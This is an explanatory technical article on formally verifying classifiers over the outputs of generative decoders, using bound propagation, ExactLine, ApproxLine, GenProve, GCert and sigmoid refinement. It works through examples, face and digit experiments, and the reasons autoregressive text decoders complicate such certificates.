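# Certifying Classifiers Through Generative Decoders, and Why Text Decoders Resist It

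## What it means to certify a classifier over a generator's outputs

A classifier is a function that gives an input one label from a fixed list, such as "pedestrian" for a photograph or "positive" for a film review. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Engineers train them on examples and then count how often they label other, held-back examples correctly. A score of 99% on that test doesn't identify the inputs that make up the remaining 1%, and it guarantees nothing about inputs that nobody collected. Neural network verification tries to provide such guarantees through proof. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) formulates the basic problem as deciding whether a property holds for every input in a given set. A proof that the property holds for every input in the set is called a certificate.

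Most certificates concern small changes to an input. For an image, the verifier proves that the label stays the same for every image that differs from it by at most a small amount in each pixel. This helps against an attacker who adds invisible noise, but not with a turned head or a snow-covered street sign, because those change thousands of pixels by large amounts. A pixel distance large enough to include the turned head would also include meaningless images. Text has the same problem. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) consider a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human, as several proposed laws would require. Users might ask "Are you a Robot?" or "Am I speaking with a person?", which share almost no words. Nobody can simply write down the set of inputs a certificate should cover, either. *Generate and Verify* (2020) concludes that one cannot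 state mathematically that a classifier recognises pedestrians correctly without a learned model of what the camera sees.

A generative model supplies such a description. Its decoder, written G, maps a latent code z (a vector, often of a few dozen numbers) to an output such as an image or a sentence. In a well-trained model nearby codes usually give similar outputs, and a move through the latent space can turn a head or dim a light. So a simple set S of latent codes, such as a line segment, a box or a ball, can stand for a set of images that no formula about pixels would capture. If C is the classifier and y the right label, the property to prove is

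C(G(z)) = y for every z in S.

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev proved a property of this kind for faces in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020). They took a photograph of a head turned to one side, flipped it horizontally, and used an encoder (the network that maps images to latent codes) to find a code for each version. Codes on the line segment between the two decode to the head at intermediate angles. Their classifier detected 40 attributes, none related to pose, so ideally none should change along the segment. By following the segment through the network piece by piece, they proved that 32 of the 40 stay the same at every point on it, while some of the other eight do change.

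*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) uses a ball of latent codes with a fixed radius instead of a line. The generator takes an image and a latent code and returns an altered image, for example one with more fog or less light. The classifier must withstand every alteration that the codes in the ball produce.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Fijalkow and Gupta, 2019) connects the output of the generator G to the input of the classifier C and treats the result, C∘G, as one network. Its inputs are latent codes and its outputs are labels, so a verifier built for ordinary networks can check it if it supports all the layers. The combined network may also have far fewer inputs than C alone. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a network that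 steers a taxiing aircraft from 128-pixel camera images. Adding a generator in front reduced the inputs to four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two latent variables. This made it possible to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway for every image the generator can produce.

One could also search for failures. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a search that samples codes around a given input's code, narrowing the range step by step, until the decoded image or sentence changes the classifier's answer. Finding such a code disproves the property, but failing to find one doesn't prove it, because the search tries only finitely many of the infinitely many codes in S.

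### Carrying intervals through decoder and classifier

S contains infinitely many codes, so bound propagation computes, layer by layer, a set that contains every value the network can produce from them. The simplest version uses an interval for each number. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and adds a constant. Its lowest possible output comes from using the lower end of each input that has a positive weight and the upper end of each input that has a negative weight. The highest comes from doing the reverse. A ReLU, the most common nonlinear step, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so applying it to both ends of the interval gives the new interval.

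A toy example shows the method at work, and shows it failing. Let the latent code be a pair (z₁, z₂), each between 0 and 1, and let the decoder produce an "image" of two pixels:

p₁ = ReLU(z₁ − 2z₂ + 1)

p₂ = ReLU(z₁ − 2z₂ + 2)

The classifier computes the score s = p₂ − p₁ + 1 and outputs the right label whenever s is above zero.

Before the ReLU, p₁ is at least 0 − 2 + 1 = −1 and at most 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. The ReLU turns [−1, 2] into [0, 2]. The same steps put p₂ in [0, 3]. The score therefore lies between 0 − 2 + 1 = −1 and 3 − 0 + 1 = 4. Since −1 is below zero, the method has not proved the property.

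Yet the property is true, since the score never falls below 1. A score of −1 would require both p₁ = 2 and p₂ = 0, but the decoder produces the first only at the code (1, 0) and the second only at (0, 1). Intervals record the range of each pixel but not the fact that both pixels come from the same code. The box of images passed to the classifier therefore contains the image (2, 0), which the decoder never makes and the classifier would get wrong. Real decoders have the same problem on a larger scale. Mirman and colleagues point out that any convex set containing a left-facing and a right-facing head also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which is a nonsensical blend.

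There are two standard repairs. One is to cut S into smaller pieces. Halving the range of each latent number splits S into four squares, and the interval method gives a lower bound of 0.5 on each, which proves the property. The other is to keep z₁ and z₂ in the formulas for longer. Between −1 and 2 the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two end values, so p₁ ≤ ⅔(z₁ − 2z₂ + 2). The ReLU changes nothing for p₂, so p₂ is exactly z₁ − 2z₂ + 2. Subtracting gives s ≥ ⅓(z₁ − 2z₂ + 2) + 1, which is at least 1, the true minimum.

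Both repairs require more computation. Halving the range of every coordinate makes 4 pieces in two dimensions and more than four billion in 32, the size of the smaller latent spaces that Mirman and colleagues used. Linear bounds take longer to compute than intervals, and they also leave a gap wherever a ReLU's input may be either negative or positive. α-CROWN narrows this gap by using gradient descent to adjust the slopes of its lower lines. Le and colleagues describe it as slower than intervals but the tightest of the methods that use bounds alone.

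### Sound, complete and vacuous

A method is sound if it never certifies a false property. Interval propagation is sound because the interval at every layer contains all the values that can occur, and perhaps others. If the property holds for every value in the output interval, it holds for every output that can occur.

A method is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or produces a genuine counterexample. Interval propagation is not complete, and in the toy example it can only return "unknown". *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) describes how a verifier that checks a specification over a ball of latent codes can reject a model that satisfies the specification, because the computed bound is loose. Some complete methods repeatedly split the region and use fast bounds to discard the pieces already proved, while others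 encode the whole network as a problem for an integer-programming or logic solver. But the verification problem is NP-hard in general, and the running time of every known algorithm for it can grow extremely quickly with the size of the network.

A bound is vacuous if it is valid but too loose to prove anything. Le and colleagues got a vacuous bound for a large decoder that reconstructs images from noisy radio signals. Their upper bound on the average pixel error over a region of latent codes was above 1 at every noise level, but pixel values were scaled from 0 to 1, so the error could never exceed 1. They then retrained the decoder with a penalty on its sensitivity, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. This lowered their upper bound on the sensitivity from 215.6 to 25.5, and the bound on the error fell to 0.08. Whether a bound is vacuous therefore depends on the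 network as well as the method, and sometimes the network is easier to change.

Verification can fail in three distinct ways, though people tend to report all of them as "verification does not work here". The proof can be wrong, which makes the certificate worthless. The proof can be valid but its bound vacuous, so we learn nothing about the classifier. Or an exact computation can be correct in principle but too large to finish.

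So far the property has had to hold for every code in S, which is sometimes the wrong requirement. Many generative models draw their latent codes from a Gaussian distribution, under which any vector is possible, however unlikely. Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, observe that extreme codes can decode to garbage, so a worst-case claim over all codes tends to be trivial or meaningless. They instead seek to prove that the output breaks a rule with probability at most ε. Their method picks a box of latent codes, bounds the chance of a violation using limits that hold inside the box, and adds the probability that a code falls outside it. This gives a true upper bound on the probability of failure without sampling.

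A guarantee about a probability is easily confused with a guarantee that holds only with some probability. In one experiment, Mirman and colleagues added a moustache to a face by moving along a line in latent space, and asked on what fraction of the line the attribute "no beard" keeps its original value. They proved that the fraction lies between 0.83522 and 0.83528. This guarantee is deterministic, so the fraction is certain to lie in that range. If they had drawn random codes from the line and counted, they could have stated a similar range only with some level of confidence. At the 99.99% level they used for comparison, one such range in ten thousand may be wrong.

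Fijalkow and Gupta combine the two. Their "global robustness" is the probability that, for a randomly drawn code, every code within a small distance of it also decodes to a correctly classified image. One can measure this by sampling codes and trying to prove the property around each. They estimate that 10,000 samples give the probability to within about 0.01, and that one proof on a medium-sized network takes from dozens of seconds to a few minutes. At 30 seconds per proof, certifying a single classifier would take about three and a half days. In their experiments, they looked for counterexamples instead.

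### How a text decoder produces a sentence

An image decoder runs once and outputs all its pixels. A text decoder runs many times. Its output is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, and it chooses them one after another, each choice depending on the ones before. This is autoregressive decoding. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, built a decoder of this kind that starts from a latent code for the whole sentence. The procedure has a common core across architectures, which we can write as a recurrence. Let x₀ be a special token that marks the beginning of a sentence, and let the starting hidden state h₀ be a function of z. Then, for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

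1. Hidden state: hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, E(xₜ₋₁), z)
2. Logits: ℓₜ = W hₜ + b
3. Token: xₜ = the token v with the highest logit ℓₜ[v] (greedy), or a random draw from softmax(ℓₜ) (sampled)
4. Stop if xₜ is the end-of-sequence token or t has reached a maximum length T; otherwise return to step 1.

The sentence G(z) is x₁, x₂, … up to the stop.

The hidden state hₜ holds the decoder's information about the latent code and the tokens so far. In the recurrent networks of Bowman and colleagues, it is a single vector. In a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, it stands for the stored vectors of all earlier positions. E is a table that holds one vector, the embedding, for each token, and the decoder feeds the embedding of the last chosen token into the next step. The latent code may enter only through h₀ or also at every step. Bowman and colleagues tried the second option and noticed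 little difference in performance.

The logits are scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Greedy decoding takes the first token every time, and sampling takes it about two times in three. The SONAR text autoencoder, which *SPARTA* (2025) uses to produce paraphrases, instead decodes by beam search, which keeps the five most promising partial sentences as it decodes and then selects one.

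Under greedy decoding, G is an ordinary function of z, so "C(G(z)) = y for every z in S" means the same thing as it did for images. Under sampling, the same z can produce different sentences, so we must specify whether the property covers all possible draws or only a stated share of them.

Steps 1 and 2 use the same kind of arithmetic as an image decoder, and bounds pass through them in the same way. But step 3 turns a list of continuous scores into one discrete token, and a very small change in z can change that token and everything after it.

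### What the proof leaves out

Every certificate of this kind covers only the outputs that G produces from S. If the generator never produces a sign half hidden by snow, even a perfect proof about C∘G does not cover such signs. Katz and colleagues say their guarantees are only as strong as the expressiveness of the generative model.

To check whether a generator was expressive enough, Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each real training image to the closest image the generator could make. One of their simplified generators showed signs of mode collapse, a common defect in which a generator produces only a few variants of what it should, while another, trained to copy a larger generator, matched the real images closely. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, turn the same idea into a definition. Given an image and a real altered version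 of it, the generator passes if some code in S decodes to within a distance δ of the altered version. They also prove that conditional variational autoencoders meet this condition if training has gone well enough. In practice, one can run the test only on the pairs one has, so although the certificate is a theorem about the generator's outputs, the evidence that those outputs cover the real alterations is statistical.

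In Fijalkow and Gupta's experiments on handwritten digits, a classifier's score seems to depend much more on the kind of data the generator learned from than on which particular examples it saw. Their smallest classifier scored 99.79% on the usual test images, 98.89% on the output of a generator trained on ordinary digits, and 92.82% on the output of a generator trained on digits that had also been rotated, sheared and shifted. Two generators trained in the same way on separate halves of a larger dataset gave much the same results.

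A generator can also produce outputs that don't resemble real data. Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, and 4 of the digits were rubbish or were misread. No classifier should have to label a scribble "8", but a property that covers every code in S requires this if one of the codes decodes to a scribble. A proof may therefore fail because of the generator rather than the classifier. Wu and colleagues recommend looking at the counterexample to see which network caused the failure. Counterexamples are informative when the generator is good. *VeriFlow* (2024) uses a generative model to restrict the inputs to a digit classifier, and the counterexamples it reports look like real sevens and eights.

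The worry is more serious for text, because a short step in latent space can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Bowman and colleagues decoded points along a line between two codes and got "i want to be with you" followed by "i do n't want to be with you". They also found that sentences with similar syntax and topic but opposite sentiment can have similar codes. The problem persists in newer models. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a code halfway between two texts often decodes to locally coherent phrases, but that straight lines through the latent space do not reliably preserve meaning. On a line like the one from Bowman and colleagues, a correct sentiment classifier should change its answer partway, so a proof that it never does would certify a mistake. Before trying to prove C(G(z)) = y for a region of sentences, someone therefore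 has to check that y is the right label throughout the region. Casadio and colleagues face a similar problem, the embedding gap, when they certify text classifiers on regions of embedding space without a decoder.

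## Following a line of latent codes through an image decoder

A line segment is the simplest region that contains infinitely many latent codes. Mirman and colleagues proved that 32 attributes of a turning head remain stable along one such segment. A verifier can also follow a segment through a network exactly, provided the network consists only of certain kinds of layer.

### Splitting a segment exactly

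An affine layer maps a straight segment to another straight segment. The point a quarter of the way along the old segment goes to the point a quarter of the way along the new one, so the two endpoints determine every point in between. A ReLU layer bends the segment only where one of its inputs changes sign. Between two such places, it sets some coordinates to zero and leaves the others alone, which is also an affine operation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) uses this observation in an algorithm called ExactLine, which cuts the segment wherever a ReLU input changes sign and then treats each piece as a separate segment.

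Their example is a tiny network that takes a person's age a and income b (in thousands of dollars) and computes two numbers for a loan application:

approval score = ReLU(−1.7a + b + 3)

extra premium = ReLU(2a − 1.3b + 3)

Someone aged 20 who earns $30,000 expects to earn $50,000 at 30, with steady rises in between. Along this segment, the input to the first ReLU goes from −1 to 2, so it crosses zero a third of the way along. The input to the second goes from 4 to −2 and crosses zero at two thirds. ExactLine therefore cuts the segment at ages 23⅓ and 26⅔. The approval score is zero on the first piece, the premium is zero on the last, and both change at a constant rate in the middle. The network's outputs at the two endpoints and two cuts therefore determine its output throughout the ten years. In general, a coordinate that goes from q to r crosses zero q/(q − r) of the way along, if that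 fraction lies between 0 and 1.

In a deeper network, the next layer cuts each of these pieces again. The algorithm also handles max-pooling layers, which keep the largest number in each small window of an image, by cutting wherever a different number becomes the largest.

Along one straight piece, each of the d units in a ReLU layer can change sign at most once, so the layer splits the piece into at most d + 1 pieces. After l layers there are at most on the order of dˡ pieces, which is polynomial in the width of the network for a fixed number of layers. Sotoudeh and Thakur compare this with an earlier exact method that accepts regions of any dimension and tries every combination of signs, which gives a worst case on the order of (2ᵈ)ˡ. For three layers of 100 units, the bound is about a million pieces, compared with a 91-digit number for the earlier method. In practice most units never change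 sign along the segment, and the algorithm often finishes in seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

An exact method can also find behavior that sampling misses. Sotoudeh and Thakur applied ExactLine to an aircraft collision-avoidance network and varied the distance to the other aircraft along a line. In a stretch where the network's output was otherwise a weak left turn, they found a band of "strong left" that fell between the sample points of the usual plot.

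### Replacing short pieces with boxes

Decoders are harder to follow than classifiers. A decoder has to bend a straight line of codes into the curve of images that shows a turning head, and Mirman and colleagues observe that better decoders produce more pieces. Exact splitting often exhausted the memory of their graphics card. Their method, ApproxLine, keeps most of the pieces exact and covers the rest with boxes:

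1. Encode the two images and take the segment between their codes e₁ and e₂. Give it weight 1.
2. At each ReLU layer, cut every segment where a coordinate changes sign. Divide its weight among the parts in proportion to their lengths.
3. Map the endpoints of each segment to the next layer.
4. If a chain of segments has grown too long, replace runs of short neighbouring segments with the smallest box around them. Add up their weights to get the weight of the box, and use interval arithmetic to carry the box through the remaining layers.
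5. At the output, add up the weights of the pieces that have the desired property.

The weight of a piece is the probability that a code drawn uniformly from the original segment ends up in it. Affine layers move the pieces but don't change these probabilities.

Mirman and colleagues work through an example in which an "image" has only two numbers. The decoder bends the segment into a chain of four pieces that joins the points (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). The pieces have weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, which are the shares of the latent codes that map to each piece. These shares need not match the pieces' lengths. The first piece is more than four times as long as the second, yet each comes from a fifth of the codes.

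The next layer is a ReLU. The first and third pieces each cross zero halfway, so each splits in half. The chain now has six pieces and runs through (1, 2), (0, 2.5), (0, 3), (0, 3.5), (0, 4), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2), with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The first five pieces are short and close together, so ApproxLine replaces them with one box, in which the first number lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 2 and 4.5. The box's weight is the sum of theirs, 0.6. The long last piece remains a segment. Storing the exact chain takes seven points, while the box and the segment take two each.

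The final layer computes two scores, and the classifier chooses class 1 if the first score is higher. Interval arithmetic shows that the first score is higher everywhere in the box, so the probability of class 1 is at least 0.6. The segment contains a point with scores 2.75 and 3, which belongs to the other class, so under the simplest rule the segment adds nothing to the lower bound. But the segment begins at (1, 4.5), a corner of the box, so part of it belongs to class 1, and the upper bound must include the segment's whole weight. The bounds are therefore 0.6 and 1.

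The verifier can compute the segment's contribution exactly because the codes are spread evenly along it. It finds the point where the two scores are equal and counts only the part of the segment in the desired class. If that point lay a quarter of the way along, the probability of class 1 would be exactly 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. This does not work for a box, since the codes could be anywhere inside it. In the full method, segments therefore add the same exact amount to both bounds, and the gap between the bounds equals the total weight of the boxes that lie partly inside and partly outside the desired class. To prove that a label never changes, the verifier must show that every segment and box lies entirely inside the class.

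If ApproxLine never uses boxes, it gives the same result as ExactLine. If it boxes the whole segment at the start, it becomes plain interval propagation. To choose between these extremes, it applies a rule before each convolutional layer to chains with more than 1,000 endpoints. It moves along the chain, boxing consecutive pieces until it reaches one that is too long or the box contains enough endpoints. In the face experiments, only the shortest 2% of pieces initially counted as short enough to box. If the graphics card still ran out of memory, the program restarted with a coarser setting.

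### The pixel average of two faces

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Boxes are convex, and so are zonotopes, which are the shapes produced by applying affine maps to boxes. A zonotope can represent two pixels rising and falling together, which a box cannot. Zonotope methods and most other fast methods beyond plain intervals are convex relaxations, which replace the true set of values at each layer with a convex set that contains it.

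If the latent codes e₁ and e₂ decode to a left-facing and a right-facing head, the midpoint of the segment between them should decode to a face seen from the front, G(½e₁ + ½e₂). Averaging the two images instead gives ½G(e₁) + ½G(e₂), a nonsensical blend of the two heads. Every convex set that contains both images also contains this blend, so a verifier that uses a convex relaxation must prove that the classifier gives the right answer on it, even though nobody trained the classifier on such images.

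Tighter bounds on the decoder do not solve this problem. Any convex relaxation must contain the convex hull of the decoded images, which is the smallest convex set around them, and the hull already contains the average. ApproxLine avoids this problem because the union of its pieces doesn't have to be convex. In the two-number example, the average of the two ends of the chain, (1, 2) and (3.5, 2), is (2.25, 2), which is not on the chain and lies outside both the box and the remaining segment.

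The argument assumes that one convex set must cover the whole segment. Cutting the segment into many short parts first would leave only blends of nearly identical faces in each hull, and a convex method might then succeed on every part. ApproxLine adds a way to place the cuts where the path of decoder outputs changes direction, and to merge pieces again where precision matters least.

### Experiments on faces

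The experiments used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes such as "bald" and "young". Mirman and colleagues trained a decoder with 74,128 neurons to produce 64-by-64-pixel images, and an attribute detector with 24,676 neurons. They chose 100 pairs of photographs in which both faces had the same attributes. For each pair, they calculated bounds on the fraction of the segment between the two photographs' codes where the detector gives the same answer as at the start. Each method had 60 seconds per calculation, and if it ran out of time or memory, they recorded the useless bounds 0 and 1.

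ApproxLine took under 30 seconds and produced bounds less than 0.002 apart on average. Exact splitting and random sampling took about as long, but their average intervals were much wider. Exact splitting often ran out of memory, which a larger machine might fix, and sampling often ran out of time. HZono, a method based on zonotopes, was the fastest, but its bounds were too loose to prove anything.

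More precise zonotope methods needed too much memory for the face networks, so Mirman and colleagues tested two of them, Zonotope and DeepZono, on networks for handwritten digits. Neither proved anything on any of 100 pairs. Exact splitting succeeded on the digit networks but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine. The paper gives the size of the digit decoder as 74,128 neurons in one place and 14,512 in another, so it is hard to judge how far this comparison applies to the face networks.

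For the turning head, the detector's answer does change somewhere on the segment for every attribute that ApproxLine could not prove, so loose bounds did not cause those failures. ApproxLine also bounded the average fraction of the segment on which the detector is correct, for four autoencoders. The bounds were less than 0.000003 apart, and each took less than 50 seconds to compute.

The moustache experiment moved the face's code along twice a "moustache" vector computed from the training photographs. Along this line, 30 of the 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", provably never change. The bounds of 0.83522 and 0.83528 for "no beard" mean that the detector's answer is different on about a sixth of the line.

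We can't tell from that figure alone which network is at fault. The detector may confuse moustaches with beards, or the decoder may draw a beard together with the moustache, since many men in photographs have both. Mirman and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation tests the detector if we trust the decoder, the decoder if we trust the detector, and only the agreement between them if we trust neither.

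*Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), published at the programming languages conference PLDI, presents GenProve, the successor to ApproxLine. Like ApproxLine, GenProve tracks non-convex sets of activation values and probability distributions over them, and it gives guarantees both for every point and for a fraction of points. The main change is in scope, since the preprint introduced a method for line segments and tried it on two kinds of edit, while the conference paper offers a general verifier for the changes a generative model can make to an image, including changes of age and hair colour.

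### Making a segment stand for one change

How useful a proof about a segment is depends on the images along it. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, raise three objections to the segments that GenProve uses. First, GenProve needs an image for each end, so testing a classifier on a dog lying down requires an existing picture of the same dog lying down. Second, the images in between may change in unintended ways, as when a face changes gender while the head turns. Third, the segment may leave the intended range. For example, the decoder might produce an image rotated by 90° between an upright image and a copy rotated by 30°.

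GCert, a system by Yuan and colleagues, starts from a single image with code z and moves the code in a chosen direction s. The segment consists of the codes z + δs, where δ goes from 0 to a maximum. They want the generator to have independence, meaning that each direction changes only one feature of the image, and continuity, meaning that the feature changes gradually along the segment.

GCert finds independent directions by computing the Jacobian J of the decoder at z, a matrix that records how fast each pixel changes as each latent number changes. The product JᵀJ measures how much the image changes for a small step in any direction. GCert splits this product into a low-rank matrix and a remainder that it treats as noise. A standard factorisation of the low-rank matrix gives perpendicular directions, only some of which noticeably affect the image. Faces of 256 by 256 pixels had about 35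 such directions, while the much smaller and more varied CIFAR-10 pictures had only two to four. To change the eyes alone, GCert takes a direction that affects the eyes and projects it onto the directions that leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

Perpendicular directions are geometrically independent, but each one may not match a feature a person would name. The Jacobian also describes only small steps around z, and the segment may be long. So independence needs checking on the decoded images. Yuan and colleagues checked features such as mouths and hair by eye. For digits, they measured the smallest rectangle around each digit and found, for example, that moving a digit sideways left its size and angle unchanged.

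For continuity they require a constant C such that, for any two codes z and z′,

(1/C) · d(z, z′) ≤ D(G(z), G(z′)) ≤ C · d(z, z′).

Here d is the distance between codes and D is the difference in meaning between images. The right-hand inequality forbids sudden jumps, and the left-hand one prevents different codes from decoding to the same image. To push a generator towards this condition, they retrain it with an extra penalty. At each step they pick two random codes z₀ and z₁ and a third code at a fraction λ of the way between them. The penalty is the distance between the third image and the mixture λG(z₁) + (1 − λ)G(z₀). (The formula in the paper has a minus sign in the mixture, but only a plus fits their explanation of it.)

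This mixture is the kind of pixel average that makes no sense as a picture of a head. If retraining only minimized the penalty, the generator would draw two overlapping faces halfway between any two codes. Retraining also keeps the original objective, which rewards realistic images, so it has to balance the two. After retraining, Yuan and colleagues estimated C on 10,000 inputs and got values between 2 and 5, depending on the dataset.

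If the segment contains every version of the image rotated by up to 30°, and nothing else, a complete verifier for the segment is also a complete verifier for rotation. Yuan and colleagues present a proof that independence and continuity guarantee this, but the inequalities limit only how fast the images change. A smooth path from 0° to 30° could satisfy them, for a large enough C, and still pass through 90°. Their tests are better evidence. They ran 10,000 checks on random points between pairs of images that differed by a known rotation, shift, scaling or shear, and every image they checked stayed within the intended range. The verifier is complete for the images on the segment, but the evidence that these are exactly the rotated images comes from samples.

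Exact splitting also requires a piecewise-linear decoder, one that is affine on each of finitely many pieces. Many image decoders end with a smooth function that maps pixel values to between 0 and 1. Yuan and colleagues replaced this function with two ReLUs that clip values to that range, then ran ExactLine on the decoder and classifier together. They assume the decoder has about as many layers as the classifier. For a classifier with L layers of width N, the worst-case complexity is then on the order of N²ᴸ, compared with (2ᴺ)ᴸ for earlier complete methods.

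They tested this on four classifiers of handwritten digits. For each of 100 digits they found the largest change under which the label provably stays the same. The averages were:

| Classifier | Rotation | Shift | Scaling | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fully connected layers | 41.1° | 6.5 pixels | 32% | 0.98 s |
| 2 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 52.9° | 7.6 pixels | 39% | 1.76 s |
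| 4 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 72.3° | 9.1 pixels | 44% | 3.86 s |
| Same layers, trained also on altered digits | 90.0° | 9.3 pixels | 51% | 3.85 s |

These are true limits of the classifiers on the generated images, since a complete verifier leaves no safe range unproved.

Yuan and colleagues also compared GCert with DeepG, an earlier system that calculates bounds on each pixel directly from the formula for rotating or shifting an image. For rotations of up to 30°, the average gap between a pixel's lower and upper bounds was 0.075 with GCert and 0.120 with DeepG. For shifts of up to four pixels, it was 0.087 with GCert and 0.144 with DeepG. GCert's intervals are about 40% narrower in both cases. The paper's introduction claims "around 60% tighter", which seems to refer to how much wider DeepG's intervals are. However, DeepG's bounds cover the images given by the formula, while GCert's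 cover the images its generator produces, so a generator that produced too little variation would also give narrow intervals.

GCert can also pass its segments to other verifiers. Yuan and colleagues used one of these, GenProve, to test a network that predicts whether two photographs show the same person. When the head turned in one photograph, the network's answer stayed the same on at least 97.6% of the segment. When the eyes closed or glasses appeared, the share was between 60.3% and 69.7%.

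A faster, incomplete verifier, run on 500 road images of 256 by 128 pixels, proved that the decision of a network that steers a car holds under light fog for 96.2% of the images and under heavy fog for 61.7%. The decision may also hold for some of the remaining images.

### What the decoder must be like

All of these methods depend on the region being a line, but they also need three things from the decoder. The most basic is piecewise linearity, which lets the two endpoints of each linear piece determine every point between them. If a decoder has smooth curves, one must either replace them, as GCert does, or accept looser bounds.

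The decoder must also be continuous. Neighbouring pieces of a continuous decoder's output share an endpoint, so a run of short pieces fits inside a small box. If the output jumped between pieces, a box around both would have to span the jump and include many outputs the decoder never produces. GCert needs a stronger form of continuity, in which the image changes at a limited rate, because only then can a segment represent one gradual change.

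Finally, the decoder must produce its whole output in one forward pass. The number of pieces can grow as dˡ, which is manageable only if the number of layers l is small and fixed. If a decoder with three ReLU layers ran twenty times and fed each result into the next run, the exponent would be 60.

Yuan and colleagues write that their approach doesn't depend on how the generator works, and that it could handle text given a text generator. But a greedy text decoder runs once per token, and its output jumps from one sentence to another wherever two logits tie for the highest score.

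## Covering latent regions of more than one dimension

A segment of latent codes can represent one gradual change, such as a head turning or fog thickening. But fog and light can change together, and a generator may use several latent numbers to describe fog alone. The region to cover is then a box or a ball, and splitting it exactly soon takes too much computation. Each unit in the first ReLU layer can cut the region along a flat boundary. A hundred such boundaries cut a line into at most 101 pieces, a square into 5,051, and an eight-dimensional box into about 203 billion. Later layers cut every piece again. Each piece also takes more memory, since a segment is defined by two endpoints but an eight-dimensional box has 256 corners.

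Verifiers for boxes and balls therefore return to convex relaxations and split only where the bounds are too loose. The nonsensical blend of two faces matters less in a small ball, where all the codes decode to similar images. In practice, the ball can grow only until the bounds become vacuous or the computation runs out of time.

### Refining the sigmoids

Wu and colleagues train a conditional variational autoencoder on pairs of images, one original and one altered, for example by a shear that slants a handwritten digit. Its decoder G takes the original image x and a latent code of eight numbers. Two further networks compute a centre μ(x) and a spread σ(x) for the codes that are plausible for x. The set of images to certify is

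S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }.

The radius δ is in units of σ(x), so the same δ can allow a strong slant for one image and a weak slant for another.

The decoder's last layer is an obstacle. It applies a sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), to every pixel, which makes 784 sigmoids for a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection and 3,072 for a small colour picture from CIFAR-10. A solver can treat a ReLU exactly by considering two cases, one for each straight part. A sigmoid is curved, so no finite number of cases describes it exactly. GCert avoids the problem by replacing the final curve with ReLUs. Wu and colleagues keep the sigmoids and tighten their bounds step by step:

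1. Replace each sigmoid with the area between an upper and a lower line that enclose the curve. Keep the ReLUs exact.
2. Ask a solver for a code in the ball that leads to a wrong label in this looser network. If none exists, the property is proved.
3. If the solver finds one, check its values against the true sigmoids. If they all match, the counterexample is real and the property is false.
4. If some do not match, the counterexample is spurious. For sigmoids with a wrong value, add a bound that excludes it, made of two line segments that meet on the true curve. Return to step 2.

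Verification researchers call this loop counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. Suppose the input to one sigmoid lies between 0 and 2, and the lower line joins the two ends of the curve, (0, 0.5) and (2, 0.881). At an input of 1, this line allows an output as low as 0.690, but the true output is 0.731. If the solver returns a counterexample in which this input is 1 and the pixel equals 0.70, the refinement step rules it out by adding a lower bound that runs from (0, 0.5) through (1, 0.731) to (2, 0.881).

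A bound with two segments can give the solver two more cases to consider, so adding one for every pixel would give it too many. Wu and colleagues add at most 30 in the first round and double the limit each round after that. When they instead added finer bounds to every sigmoid from the start, they certified smaller balls. They prove that each round removes the spurious counterexample that prompted it and that the loop never certifies a false property, but not that the loop ends, so in practice it needs a time limit.

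To measure the benefit, they compared three verifiers on the first 100 correctly classified test images. The first uses linear bounds alone. The second adds a search that splits the ReLUs into cases but keeps the original lines around the sigmoids. The third also refines the sigmoids. Each verifier had 20 minutes per check, and the radius grew in steps of 0.02. The table gives the largest δ that each verifier proved, averaged over the images.

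| Shift | Generator | Classifier | Linear bounds | With ReLU search | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST shear | 200 hidden units | 32 + 32 units | 0.104 | 0.139 | 0.157 |
| MNIST shear | 400 hidden units | 32 + 32 units | 0.080 | 0.106 | 0.118 |
| MNIST shear | 200 hidden units | 64 + 32 units | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.150 |
| MNIST shear | 400 hidden units | 64 + 32 units | 0.081 | 0.112 | 0.121 |
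| MNIST shear | 200 hidden units | 128 + 64 units | 0.099 | 0.135 | 0.146 |
| MNIST shear | 400 hidden units | 128 + 64 units | 0.082 | 0.116 | 0.122 |
| CIFAR-10 fog | 1×1 filters | smaller | 0.219 | 0.273 | 0.287 |
| CIFAR-10 fog | 3×3 filters | smaller | 0.131 | 0.180 | 0.194 |
| CIFAR-10 fog | 1×1 filters | larger | 0.176 | 0.242 | 0.253 |
| CIFAR-10 fog | 3×3 filters | larger | 0.120 | 0.154 | 0.172 |

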